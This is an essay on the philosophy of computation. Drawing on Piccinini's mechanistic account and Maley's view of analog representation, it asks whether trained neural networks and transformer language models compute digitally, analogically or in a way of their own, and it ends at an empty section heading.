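# Whether neural networks perform digital computation, and how their components are told apart

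## What digital computation requires of a physical system

In digital computation, a system such as an ordinary computer takes in a sequence of symbols from a finite set, such as 0 and 1, and produces another sequence according to a rule. Alan Turing and other logicians worked out the mathematics for abstract machines in the 1930s. Determining whether a particular physical object computes digitally is a separate problem, and it is hard for artificial neural networks, including those underlying today's language models. These networks consist of many small units that pass numbers to one another, and the numbers vary continuously instead of switching between a few fixed values.

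Whether a network computes digitally matters to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and operations that produce it. If the network works with a finite set of internal states, a researcher can hope to list them and tabulate the transitions between them. Such a table will misdescribe a network that works with continuous quantities, and the explanation has to show how one quantity varies with another.

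A system can vary continuously and still compute digitally, as the voltage in a logic gate does. A logic gate is a small circuit that takes one or two binary inputs and gives a binary output. A NOT gate, or inverter, for example, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. LibreTexts' *Logic Signal Voltage Levels* gives the figures for TTL, a common family of gates. Manufacturers guarantee an output between 0 and 0.5 volts for "low" and between 2.7 and 5 volts for "high". They do not guarantee how a gate will respond to an input between 0.8 and 2 volts.

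The bands for inputs are wider than the bands for outputs, which lets each gate remove small disturbances from the signal. In the 3.3-volt example in MSOE's *Logic Levels*, an inverter sending a 0 puts out at most 0.4 volts, and the next inverter accepts anything under 0.8 volts as a 0. If interference raises a 0.4-volt signal by 0.3 volts, the second inverter receives 0.7 volts, which still counts as a 0, and puts out at least 2.4 volts, a valid 1. Designers hold every gate to the rule, stated in a course from MIT OpenCourseWare, that a valid input must always produce a valid output. This keeps errors from accumulating along a chain of gates.

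A unit in a trained network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies an activation function to the sum. Unlike a logic gate, it isn't guaranteed to remove small variations in its input. If an input rises slightly, the output usually shifts slightly, and later units receive the shifted value. The question is therefore whether anything in a trained network removes these variations, as the voltage bands do in a gate.

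### The mechanistic account

*Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini, 2007) presents the mechanistic account of computation. On this account, a physical system computes when it is a mechanism whose function is to produce output strings from input strings, and possibly from its own internal states, by a general rule. Rival accounts define computation by a mapping between physical and abstract states, or by what the states represent. Piccinini wanted an account on which whether a system computes is a matter of fact, calculators compute but hurricanes do not, and a computation can go wrong.

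A mechanism, in the sense used in biology and engineering, is a system whose capacities come from how its parts and their functions are organized. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but in an explanation of circulation only the pumping is its function. Anything with a function can fail to perform it, and a machine miscomputes when it is computing a function *f* on an input *i* but outputs something other than *f(i)*. In 2007 Piccinini stayed neutral on what gives a part its function. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, reports that by 2020 Piccinini had defined a function as a causal role that regularly contributes to a goal of organisms. For a trained network, the organisms are presumably the people who use it.

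The definition does not mention meaning. Piccinini and Scarantino, in *Computation vs. Information Processing*, point out that a computer can process a nonsense string of keyboard characters just as well as the word "avocado". Most real computations operate on representations, but this definition does not require them to.

The mechanism processes digits, which are the physical counterparts of letters in a finite alphabet. Each digit is a state belonging to one of finitely many types, and the mechanism's responses determine the types. Under normal conditions, it must process two digits of the same type in the same way and two digits of different types in different ways. Different inputs can still give the same output. An AND gate gives 0 for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), but it must be able to respond differently to (1,1). Any part that can hold one type of digit must also be able to hold the others,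 since a memory cell that could settle only on 0 would not store any information.

A voltage far from both standard values is not a digit of any type. A memory cell passes through such voltages every time it switches, which is harmless as long as they do not affect the rest of the machine before the cell settles. Whether the machine has digits therefore depends partly on timing.

Digits form a string when their order affects how they are processed. The order can be spatial, as on the tape of a Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a row of squares. It can be temporal, as when a finite automaton, a simpler abstract machine with a fixed number of states, receives one symbol after another. It can also depend on addresses, as in a computer's memory, where the pieces of a long string may be far apart but a list of their locations preserves the sequence. Piccinini's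 example is a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers. It adds the first pair of digits, carries any remainder into the second pair, and so on to the fourth. The first and third pairs therefore need different wiring, and a carry that arrives too late does not affect the result.

The rule must be general, applying to every string over the alphabet, and it must depend on which digits the input contains and their order. "Put these words in alphabetical order" is such a rule. The rule only has to specify which outputs go with which inputs. The machine need not contain a statement of the rule or follow a fixed list of steps. Piccinini and Scarantino reserve the name "classical" for computation that follows a step-by-step algorithm, and count it as only one kind of digital computation. This matters for neural networks because nobody writes an algorithm into their weights.

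The last requirement concerns the system's components. Engineers explain a computer in terms of its processor and memory, those in terms of registers and circuits, and the circuits in terms of logic gates. Piccinini calls a logic gate a primitive computing component. Physics can explain how a gate works, but not by breaking its computation into simpler ones. Complex components consist of primitive ones wired together, which is possible only if the output of one is the right kind of input for another.

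### Five tests

For a system whose status is in doubt, the account comes down to five tests.

1. Finitely many types. The states that matter to the processing fall into a finite number of types. A variable fails if it can take any value in an interval and every value counts.
2. Same treatment within a type. Small differences between two states of one type have no effect on what happens next. In practice, one nudges a state and looks for a change further on.
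3. Order that matters. The same digits in a different order can produce a different output.
4. A rule covering all strings. There is a rule that fixes the output for every input string, including strings nobody has tried. A truly random numeral generator prints digits in sequence but fails, because no rule specifies which digit comes next.
5. Parts with functions. The system has organized parts, and what they are for explains what the whole does. A planetary system has parts, but they are not for anything.

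Piccinini offered the account as a description of the properties most central to computing mechanisms, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, so borderline cases are to be expected.

The digestive system meets the requirement of having parts with functions but does poorly on the others. Bites of food are the obvious candidates for digits, but they come in indefinitely many sizes and compositions, and scientists who study digestion do not sort them into types on that basis. Their order hardly matters either, since chewing and mixing turn them into a fairly uniform mass. Piccinini treats this result as an empirical finding that better science could overturn. An automatic loom fails because, although it may run a program, it performs the same operations whatever thread it receives, so its program is not a rule about input strings.

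Small devices are harder to classify. Fuentes reports an objection from the philosopher Corey Maley, who argues that if computation required only sensitivity to certain dimensions of variation, a cylinder lock would compute, since it responds only to the shape of the key. The lock would also largely meet the narrower tests for digital computation, because keys have cuts at a few standard depths, the order of the cuts matters, and the rule covers every possible key. Piccinini's 2007 paper partly answers such cases. It leaves vague how many isolated objects count as primitive components, and emphasizes systems that decompose into simpler computing parts. Logic gates can form such a system because the output of one can be the input of the next. Locks cannot be chained this way, since each needs a key as input and a turned lock is not a key.

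### From "computation" to "generic computation"

Piccinini's 2007 paper used "computation" to mean only digital computation. This excluded analog computers, which solve differential equations by manipulating continuous variables. Piccinini put "computers" in quotation marks when writing about these machines, and suggested that they shared the name partly by historical accident, since they had been called differential analyzers before digital machines existed. *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* (Piccinini 2008) used the same vocabulary and argued that many neural networks compute, that others do not, and that brains "may well fall into this last class".

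Piccinini and Scarantino then introduced a wider term, generic computation, for any process whose function is to manipulate vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is whatever the system processes, and only the differences between its values matter, not the material that carries them. Digital and analog computation are both kinds of generic computation. Piccinini and Scarantino excluded continuous variables from digital computation because an analog machine always has a margin of error, so it cannot always tell two nearby values apart. Continuous values also have no gap between them like the forbidden band of voltages between 0 and 1.

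This is now the standard form of the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* classifies a system as digital if it processes strings of discrete states in ways that depend on their position in the string, and as analog if it can process continuous variables by operations such as integration. Quantum computation is another kind.

In older papers, written before the meaning of "compute" changed, "does not compute" often means only "is not digital". Brains are the clearest case. In 2008 Piccinini thought that they might well not compute. In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), Piccinini and Bahar argued that neural processes do compute in the generic sense, but are in general neither digital nor analog. Most of the apparent reversal comes from the new meaning of the word, since the view that brains are not digital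 had only become firmer. In a later post, *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, Piccinini warned that literature more than ten years old is often obsolete on these questions.

A network without a finite set of state types can therefore still compute, provided that it has parts with functions and follows a rule. Calling a system a neural network also does not rule out that it is a digital computer. Piccinini's *There Are Many Kinds of Computing Systems* describes neural networks as sets of connected computing units, and digital computers as one specialized kind of neural network.

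### What a neural network is

The networks in dispute are the ones that engineers train. The textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2024), *Neural Networks*, starts from a single unit. The unit receives numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together, and adds one more number, the bias *b*:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then applies an activation function *f*, whose graph is usually a curve or a bent line, to z. The result, a = f(z), is the unit's activation. One such function, the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Another, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

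In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a sigmoid unit has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. Multiplying the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 by these weights gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09. Adding the bias makes the sum 0.87, and the sigmoid of 0.87 is 0.70. If the third input rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the sum becomes 0.96 and the activation becomes 0.72, and the unit does not restore the activation to a standard value.

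However, the formula alone does not rule out digital units. The sigmoid flattens out when the sum is very large, so sums of 10 and 12 both give activations within a ten-thousandth of 1. The perceptron, an older kind of unit, outputs 1 if its sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. With two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, it is an AND gate.

Units are usually arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the vector of activations in one of them is called a hidden state. A small network from the same chapter computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden ReLU units. Both add the two inputs, and the second then subtracts 1. The output unit takes the first hidden activation minus twice the second. For the inputs 0 and 1, the hidden state is (1, 0) and the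 output is 1. For 1 and 1, the hidden state is (2, 1) and the output is 0.

On those inputs, the network returns the same outputs as an XOR gate. Given 0 and 0.9, however, it returns 0.9, whereas an electronic gate with a slightly weak input would return 1. The network's arithmetic is the same either way, but whether it is digital depends on whether its function is to receive only 0s and 1s or any numbers.

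The weights in that example were chosen by hand, but in practice they come from training. Over many examples, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error in the output, and training adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Engineers choose the layout and the training data, but not the final weights, so they have to investigate afterwards what the hidden units do.

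A feedforward network has connections that run only forward, from layer to layer, and it gives the same output every time it receives the same input. A recurrent network has connections that loop back, so its hidden state after one input affects how it processes the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of connectionism (the study of the mind through neural networks), describes this as a form of short-term memory.

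Large language models mostly use another design, the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Transformers*. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, adds information about its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block contains an operation called attention. For a given token, attention scores the relevance of that token and each earlier one, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to form a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. In a sentence beginning "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" may draw heavily on those for "chicken" and "road". A small feedforward network in the same block then transforms the result. After the last block, the model gives every token in the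 vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the system selects one.

A transformer takes in and produces sequences of tokens from a finite list. In between, it represents each token as a vector of real numbers, 512 in the original 2017 model, and its equations don't restrict those numbers to a few values.

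## The view that most artificial networks compute digitally

Piccinini has made the main case that artificial networks compute digitally even though their activations vary continuously. The argument concerns a network's inputs and outputs, and it relies on a comparison with devices made entirely of digital parts. One influential early type of neural network was such a device.

### Networks of all-or-none units

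In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, which models the nervous system as a network of simplified neurons. At each time step, a neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires if enough of the neurons that excite it, and none of those that inhibit it, fired at the previous step. The connections never change, so these networks do not learn.

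Such neurons can act as logic gates. A neuron with two inputs is an OR gate if either input is enough to make it fire, and an AND gate if it needs both. It is an AND-NOT gate if one input excites it and the other inhibits it, because it then fires only when the exciting neuron fired and the inhibiting one did not. A neuron with a single input repeats that input one step later.

McCulloch and Pitts built a small network from these parts to reproduce an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one that stays there feels cold. The network has a heat receptor, a cold receptor, and an output neuron for each sensation. A relay neuron repeats the cold receptor's signal one step later. An AND-NOT neuron fires if the relay fired and the cold receptor did not. The heat output neuron is an OR gate with inputs from the heat receptor and the AND-NOT neuron. The cold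 output neuron is an AND gate with inputs from the relay and the cold receptor.

The table follows the network through four time steps, with 1 for firing and 0 for silence. The heat receptor stays silent throughout.

| Neuron | Brief touch | Lasting touch |
|---|---|---|
| Cold receptor | 1000 | 1111 |
| Relay | 0100 | 0111 |
| AND-NOT | 0010 | 0000 |
| Sensation of heat | 0001 | 0000 |
| Sensation of cold | 0000 | 0011 |

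This network easily meets the criteria for digital computation. Each neuron has two states, and nothing in the model depends on how strongly a neuron fires. The order of the digits also matters, since the input 1100 makes the cold-sensation neuron fire but 1010 does not. The wiring determines the output for every input string.

McCulloch and Pitts showed how to write a logical formula for any network without loops, and how to build a network for any such formula. The formula must be false when every input is silent, because a neuron without stimulation cannot fire. A NOT gate therefore needs an extra input that fires all the time. According to *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, John von Neumann borrowed their notation in 1945 for the first paper on the design of an electronic general-purpose digital computer. *The Computational Theory of Cognition* classifies the networks as finite automata,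 or Turing machines without tapes.

McCulloch and Pitts's networks were digital because their neurons fired all or none and did so in shared time steps. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, traces the shared steps to an assumption that every neuron takes the same time to respond. Pitts had belonged to a group of biophysicists in Chicago who described the frequency of nerve impulses with differential equations, and the assumption let him and McCulloch replace those equations with logic. Biological neurons also fire all or none, but they have no shared time step. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, counts their signals as nondigital, partly because the frequency and timing of the impulses matter and both vary by degrees.

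### Networks with graded activations

In most trained networks, unit activations vary by degrees, so the comparison with logic gates does not apply to individual units. Piccinini still argued in *Computing Mechanisms* that most of these networks compute digitally.

1. A mechanism computes digitally if its function is to produce output strings of digits from input strings of digits by a general rule.
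2. Artificial neural networks are mechanisms, because they consist of organized units with functions.
3. In most of these networks, the activations of the input and output units count as inputs and outputs only when they come close to certain standard values at functionally significant times.
4. A state that counts only when it is close to a standard value is a digit, even if the underlying quantity varies continuously. A layer of such states is a string.
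5. A general rule relates the input strings to the output strings.
6. Most artificial neural networks therefore compute digitally.

The fourth premise is hard to reject, since the same reasoning makes an electronic computer digital despite its continuous voltages.

The fifth premise met more resistance, because many philosophers held that a system computes only if it executes a program, and a trained network does not seem to contain one. In a blog post titled *Connectionist Computation*, Piccinini writes that on this view, networks either execute programs after all, as Martin Roth argued in 2005, or do not compute. In a conference paper with the same title, Piccinini (2007) rejects this view and argues that a network computes without a program as long as some rule fixes which output goes with which input.

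The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which fits networks used to answer yes-or-no questions. The output of a sigmoid unit never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so anyone who wants a definite answer has to treat 0.97 as a 1. Piccinini supports the premise by pointing to how theorists describe networks when they study which functions networks compute, and he cites classic work by John Hopfield and by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

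Other networks, such as one that forecasts temperature, do not fit this view. Forecasts of 14.2 and 14.3 degrees are different, and there are no standard values for the network's output to approach. Whether most networks compute digitally therefore depends on which networks people build and what they use them for, so the answer could change from one decade to the next.

### The four theses of 2008

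Piccinini returned to the question a year later in *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't*, where "compute" still has the narrow sense that belongs to digital computation. Piccinini defends four theses:

- Many neural networks compute.
- Some neural networks compute in a classical way. Ordinary digital computers are among them, since they are very large networks of logic gates.
- Other neural networks compute in a nonclassical way.
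- Yet other neural networks do not compute, and brains may be among them.

Under the 2007 paper's criteria, McCulloch and Pitts's networks belong in the same class as digital computers because their units are logic gates. A trained network with graded units and yes-or-no outputs computes nonclassically. It turns strings of digits into strings of digits, but its units need not be gates, and Piccinini held that its computation does not split into simpler ones. The temperature forecaster does not compute in this sense, but it may well compute in the wider, generic sense that Piccinini adopted later.

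### Tokens as digits

Present-day language models came after this argument, but their inputs fit it better than those of the networks it was about. The input to a language model is a string of digits without any rounding. Tokens come from a fixed list, with nothing between them, and the model looks up the same vector for every occurrence of a token, so there are no small differences within a type to round away. Order also matters, because the model adds information about each token's position.

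The output fits the third premise less well, because the probabilities that the network gives to the tokens can take any value between 0 and 1. To fit, they would have to be close to standard values, such as 1 for a single token and 0 for all the others. They sometimes are, when only one continuation is plausible, but often several tokens have substantial probabilities. The output becomes a digit only when something picks a token.

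The simplest way to choose a token is to pick the most probable one. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a disturbance changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this method still picks the same token. That token joins the input for the next pass through the network, and the disturbance to the probabilities has no further effect. The choice removes small variations, much as a logic gate does, but without the gate's safety margin. When the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.401 and 0.399, lowering the first by 0.002 and raising the second by the same amount reverses their order.

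Many systems instead use sampling, which means choosing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling seems to fail the requirement of a general rule, just as a truly random numeral generator does. But Piccinini allows that random strings can play a part in a computation, which suggests a way to meet it. Software typically samples by drawing a number between 0 and 1, dividing that interval among the tokens according to their probabilities, and picking the token whose share contains the number. If the number counts as a further input, a rule again determines the output.

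The repair leaves a different problem. Suppose the software draws the number 0.65 and the first token's share starts at 0. The software picks this token if its probability is 0.66, but not if it is 0.64. A different draw, such as 0.715, would separate 0.71 from 0.72. Over many draws, any difference in probability changes how often a token appears, so the system does not treat any range of probabilities as equivalent. The network's output is then a continuous quantity.

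The argument therefore works for language models only if choosing a token is part of the computing system. There are good reasons to place this step outside the network. Programmers write the code for it by hand, it has no trained weights, and a user can switch from sampling to picking the most probable token without altering the network. Basic training on text also involves no choice of token. It raises the probability that the network gives to the token that came next, and even a slight increase reduces the error.

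One reason to include the choice of token is that people use a chatbot to get text, not lists of probabilities, and on the mechanistic account a system's function helps determine what it computes. The code that chooses a token receives probabilities and produces a digit. In this respect it is closer to what Piccinini calls an input device, which turns outside stimuli into strings of digits, than to an output device, which receives digits that the processor has already produced.

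The most defensible answer is that the network computes digitally only together with the code around it. The network turns a string of tokens into continuous quantities, and the code uses these, plus any random numbers, to produce another string of tokens. When researchers use a language model only to measure how probable a given text is, the code chooses no tokens, so Piccinini's argument does not apply.

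### The objection from hidden states

Even for a complete text generator, the argument applies only to the system's inputs and outputs. It does not establish whether the hidden states between them are digital, because a system can have digital inputs and outputs without doing anything digital in between.

For example, suppose an adding device receives the binary numbers 0101 and 0011, which are 5 and 3. It converts them into electric currents of 5 and 3 milliamps, joins the two wires, measures the total of 8 milliamps, and prints 1000. If the total drifts to 8.2 milliamps, the meter rounds it to 8 and the answer is still correct. The device gives the same answers as a circuit of logic gates, but it never adds the numbers digit by digit or carries from one column to the next.

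Piccinini now explicitly recognizes such cases. The 2025 paper arranges networks along a spectrum, with hardwired networks of logic gates at one end and networks that encode nothing digitally at the other. In the middle are trained networks that still work in digital steps, and networks that encode inputs and outputs digitally but perform nondigital operations in between. According to Piccinini, much of the dispute over neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s was about networks in the middle of this spectrum, which each side could classify in its own favour.

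A defender of the 2007 argument can reply that input and output strings are enough to define a computation, since internal states are only an optional part of the mechanistic definition. The currents inside a logic gate's transistors vary continuously, but the gate still computes digitally because of how it responds to its inputs. The defender can treat a trained network as one very large gate that computes digitally for the same reason.

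Recurrent networks complicate the reply because their output depends on a hidden state left over from earlier inputs. If that state is continuous, a rule that mentions it is not a rule about digits alone. The defender can leave the state out of the rule by treating everything the network has received since it started as a single input string, which determines the hidden state if the starting state is fixed. A transformer needs no such adjustment because it already takes the whole string of tokens, up to its maximum length, as its input.

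The reply justifies calling the whole system digital, but makes that description much less useful. A table with four rows fully describes the computation of an AND gate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible strings of three tokens, so no one could write out such a table for a language model, let alone learn anything from it. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a computational explanation is distinctive because it uses a computational model to identify the relevant causal structure. A rule that only maps inputs to outputs identifies very little of that structure, and it would be equally true of the adding device with currents and the one with gates.

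In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Piccinini writes that language models encode information nondigitally, as "values along multidimensional continuous scales", and infers that they must process it by nondigital operations such as matrix multiplication. This claim about their inner structure is compatible with the 2007 argument, which was about what enters and leaves a network. But a continuous scale does not by itself rule out digits, since digital computers represent digits with voltages, which vary continuously. If training has sorted the hidden vectors into a finite number of groups, and later layers respond in the same way to every vector in a group, then the groups are types of digit. Finding out whether this has happened requires experiments on particular trained networks.

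## The views that networks compute by analog means or in a way of their own

If a trained network's hidden states are not digits, the network can still compute in the generic sense, and analog computation is the obvious candidate. But philosophers disagree about what makes a computation analog, and their definitions count different networks as analog.

### Quantities that stand for quantities

Scientists and engineers solved many of their equations on analog computers before digital ones replaced them. Vannevar Bush's differential analyzer of 1931 contained a part that calculated the area under a curve. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, describes a simplified version of this part. A flat disk turns at a constant speed, and a small wheel stands upright on it. The wheel stays still when it touches the centre of the disk, and it turns faster the further out it sits. The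 machine moves the wheel outwards as the curve rises and inwards as it falls. The number of turns the wheel has made gives the area so far.

Most philosophers have called such machines analog because their quantities vary continuously. In 1968, Nelson Goodman contrasted continuous and discrete systems of representation. In 1981, John Haugeland distinguished digital from analog devices by their reliability, with digital devices reading and writing their symbols perfectly and analog devices doing so only approximately. The mechanistic account follows the tradition based on continuity, defining analog computation by variables that can be continuous.

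Maley rejects the tradition and develops David Lewis's 1971 proposal that an analog representation grows or shrinks with what it represents. In a shorter essay, Maley compares two thermometers that both show 29 degrees. The digital one displays a 2 followed by a 9, and the reader has to know that the 2 counts tens. The mercury one has a centimetre of mercury for each degree, so its column is 29 centimetres high. If the temperature rises to 30 degrees, the column gets taller, but the numeral 30 is not physically larger than the numeral 29.

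Computers differ in the same way. An analog computer can represent the number 29 as 29 volts and the number 30 as 30 volts. A digital computer represents 29 as five voltages, one for each digit of the binary number 11101. To change 29 to 30, which is 11110 in binary, one voltage has to rise and another has to fall.

Maley states the definition exactly. A representation of a quantity Q is analog, with resolution r, if it meets two conditions:

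1. It has some property P, such as height or voltage, whose amount specifies Q.
2. P never falls as Q rises, and whenever two values of P differ by at least r, the larger one stands for a larger Q. (The definition also allows the reverse, where P shrinks as Q grows.)

Because Maley's account includes a resolution, it also covers quantities that change in steps. The second hand of a ticking clock, for example, has a resolution of one second. Half a second can pass without the hand moving, and a slight quiver after a tick does not represent a change in time. Maley counts both ticking and sweeping hands as analog, because in both a larger angle means that more time has passed. The definition by continuity counts only the sweeping hand as analog.

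Real analog computers also contained parts that jumped between values. In one such part, a rotating contact touched a series of wires, each connected to a different point on a resistor. Its output might jump from 9.6 volts to 7.5 and then to 2.1, with 9.6 volts representing the number 9.6, and so on. Engineers sometimes preferred these jumps to a smooth approximation, because the approximation never became completely flat after a step and the small error built up in the part that received it.

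Haugeland considered a nearly identical device and called it digital. In reply, Maley cites hybrid computers, which have both analog and digital parts. These machines need converters, which might turn 7 volts into four separate voltages for the binary number 0111. The device with the rotating contact needs no converter, and its output can go straight into a continuous adder or integrator.

The mechanistic account agrees with Maley about this device, but for a different reason. It counts a state as a digit only if small variations in that state don't affect what happens later. An integrator that receives 7.6 volts instead of 7.5 gives a different result, so these voltages are not digits, even though there are only a few of them.

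The two accounts differ on a device that works with 0, 1, 2 or 3 volts and rounds each input to the nearest volt before using it. Maley would call these voltages analog if they stand for the numbers 0 to 3. On the mechanistic account they are digits, and the device computes digitally if it processes strings of them by a rule. Both sides can agree about everything the device does, so this part of the dispute is about how to use the words "analog" and "digital".

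### When a hidden activation is analog

The small XOR network described earlier contains an analog representation in Maley's sense. Its first hidden unit adds the two inputs, so its activation equals the number of active inputs (those that are 1), and the output unit uses the size of that activation. The network's output is not an analog representation of the number of active inputs, because it goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as that number rises. The numbers that identify tokens in a language model's vocabulary are not analog representations either, because a larger token number does not represent more of anything.

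For larger networks, one must first establish that an activation represents something. Maley's definition sorts representations into kinds but does not explain what makes something a representation. Almost any circuit with a resistor can be described as multiplying a voltage, but Maley denies that most such circuits compute, because their voltages do not represent anything. Piccinini's account does not require a computing system to represent anything.

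Analog computation also requires a mechanism that manipulates the representation through the property that does the representing. A mercury thermometer is not an analog computer, because the mercury expands with heat and no mechanism operates on the column. Networks easily meet this requirement, since each unit multiplies the activations it receives by weights and adds the results. But Maley's examples are physical magnitudes such as voltages, whereas the computer running a network usually stores each activation as a binary number.

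Interpretability researchers often find that features correspond to directions in a network's activation space rather than to single units. Maley defines analog representation only for one-dimensional quantities and leaves photographs and scale models for later work. But a vector's extent along a given direction is a single number, so it can meet the definition. If larger numbers in a text push a hidden state further along some direction, the state's extent along that direction is an analog representation of their size. The definition is harder to apply to networks that represent a quantity by an angle or a position on a curve, because there may be no direction along which the state keeps growing with the quantity.

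Yes-or-no features raise a different problem, which also arises for ordinary computers. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the larger voltage represents the larger number, so a single binary digit is analog by Maley's definition, as Maley accepts. A computer's representation of seven is still digital as a whole, because how much each digit adds depends on its place, but each digit on its own is a discrete analog representation.

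This concession gives the digital view its best reply, which is that even if researchers find many activations that grow with some quantity, the patterns made up of those activations could still work as digits. Piccinini makes a similar reply to the definition by continuity in *The Resilience of Computationalism*. He argues that nearly every system is analog in a loose sense, including the weather, digestion and digital computers, because scientists can describe it with continuous variables. Continuously varying activations are therefore, on their own, weak evidence that a network is analog.

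Experiments that change the activations would be more informative. Suppose researchers find a direction along which a hidden state grows with some quantity, and they shift the state along it by different amounts. If the output changes each time as if the quantity had changed by a corresponding amount, the network is analog on either definition. If the output stays the same after small shifts and then jumps, the case for continuity fails, but Maley could still call the representation analog as long as the steps come in the right order. A code in which neighbouring quantities have unrelated patterns would count against Maley, as in binary, where 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000.

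*Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* points out that a purely continuous system also cannot check whether two real numbers are exactly equal, or do one thing if a number is above zero and another if it is not, because both operations require a jump. Siegelmann and Fishman's 1998 formal theory of analog computation therefore excluded such operations from inside the system and required its inputs and outputs to be discrete. A text-generating language model has much the same layout, since the jump happens in the code that picks a token.

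### Spike trains as a third kind

Nervous systems have led some philosophers to a category that is neither digital nor analog. Neurons signal mainly by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, and a sequence of them is a spike train. Piccinini and Bahar argued in 2013 that processing spike trains is a kind of computation of its own. The argument, which Piccinini, in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, restates in brief, runs as follows:

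1. Neural processes are computations in the generic sense. They follow rules that depend on properties such as the frequency and timing of signals, which other materials could also carry.
2. Digital computation requires strings of digits.
3. What matters in neural signals is how frequent the spikes are or when exactly they occur. Both vary by degrees, and neither is a feature of digital signals.
4. Analog computation requires continuous signals.
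5. Neural signals are not continuous, because they consist mainly of spikes, and a neuron either produces a spike or does not.
6. Neural computation is therefore neither digital nor analog.

Piccinini applies the conclusion to neural computation in general, and leaves open whether some neural processes are digital or close to it.

One objection is that a neuron's firing rate seems to be continuous. Piccinini replies that a firing rate, unlike a truly continuous variable, cannot take every value within its range. A neuron that fires 20 times in half a second has a rate of 40 spikes per second. One more spike would make the rate 42, and no rate in between is possible over that interval.

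This reply is weaker if neurons respond only to rates. According to *Philosophy of the Spike*, neuroscientists have not settled whether individual spikes matter or whether rates are enough to describe neural computation. If rates are enough, individual spikes may matter no more than individual electrons do in an analog computer, whose voltages are treated as continuous even though electrons come in whole numbers. Spikes are also not perfectly uniform, and in some neurons a wider spike has a larger effect on the next cell.

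Maley draws a different conclusion from much the same facts about neurons. For Maley, a firing rate that rises with the angle of the elbow or the loudness of a sound is a paradigm of analog representation, whether or not the rate is continuous. Piccinini agrees with Maley's main conclusion, given Maley's definition of analog computation. In *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, Piccinini reports knowing of no refutation of the argument made with Bahar. Maley's disagreement is about what "analog" should mean, so it does not refute that argument.

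### Networks without spikes

The argument does not carry over to most artificial networks, because their units do not produce spikes. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Smolensky (1988) wrote that distant areas of the cerebral cortex interact through discrete signals, whereas all the interactions between a network's units are nondiscrete. But the argument could apply directly to spiking neural networks, which some engineers build to work more like the brain.

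This reason to deny that a network is analog does not apply to networks without spikes. Under the definition based on continuity, such a network is analog if its activations vary continuously and small differences between them matter.

Placing transformers in a third category would require a new argument, perhaps one about time. In Piccinini's description, the variables in an analog computer vary continuously over time. A transformer's activations vary by degrees, but they change in separate steps, from one layer to the next. In spike trains, by contrast, the events are all-or-none but can happen at any moment. The difference in timing would put transformers in a category of their own only if analog computation requires continuous change over time as well as continuous values. The broader form of the mechanistic account mentions only continuous variables, and on that reading transformers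 would be analog.

In a 2025 paper, Piccinini classes large language models as nondigital but does not say whether they are analog or belong to a kind of their own. On Maley's account, the word "nondigital" would not settle this, because some representations may be neither digital nor analog. "Nondigital" is also the safer word for now, because calling a whole language model analog in Maley's sense would require showing that its activations generally grow with particular quantities, which is far more than showing that they vary by degrees.

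The 2025 paper also explains why discrete categories are not enough for digital computation. People and animals often divide a continuous range into categories, such as walking, jogging and running. Piccinini argues that nervous systems can do this with graded signals. If researchers found that a network's hidden states fell into clusters, they would still have to show that the network reliably distinguished the clusters and processed them as strings.

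Two anonymous readers of the paper defended the digital view by appealing to virtual machines, which are computers that exist as organized activity in another computer. One suggested that large populations of neurons, even if their activity is graded, could together form a digital virtual machine whose states correspond to those of a system that manipulates symbols. Piccinini replies that a virtual machine in the usual sense consists of data and instructions stored in a digital computer's memory, with addresses for finding them. The objection therefore depends on the brain already having digital hardware, which is the point in dispute.

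Piccinini's reply answers the literal version of the suggestion, but not a weaker one. A logic gate has digital states without stored instructions or addresses, and a trained network could likewise form digits from many graded activations.

Researchers can test for this by swapping one hidden vector for another of the same supposed type, which should change nothing later in the network. They can then reorder the types, which should change the output for at least some inputs.

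### Symbols as approximations

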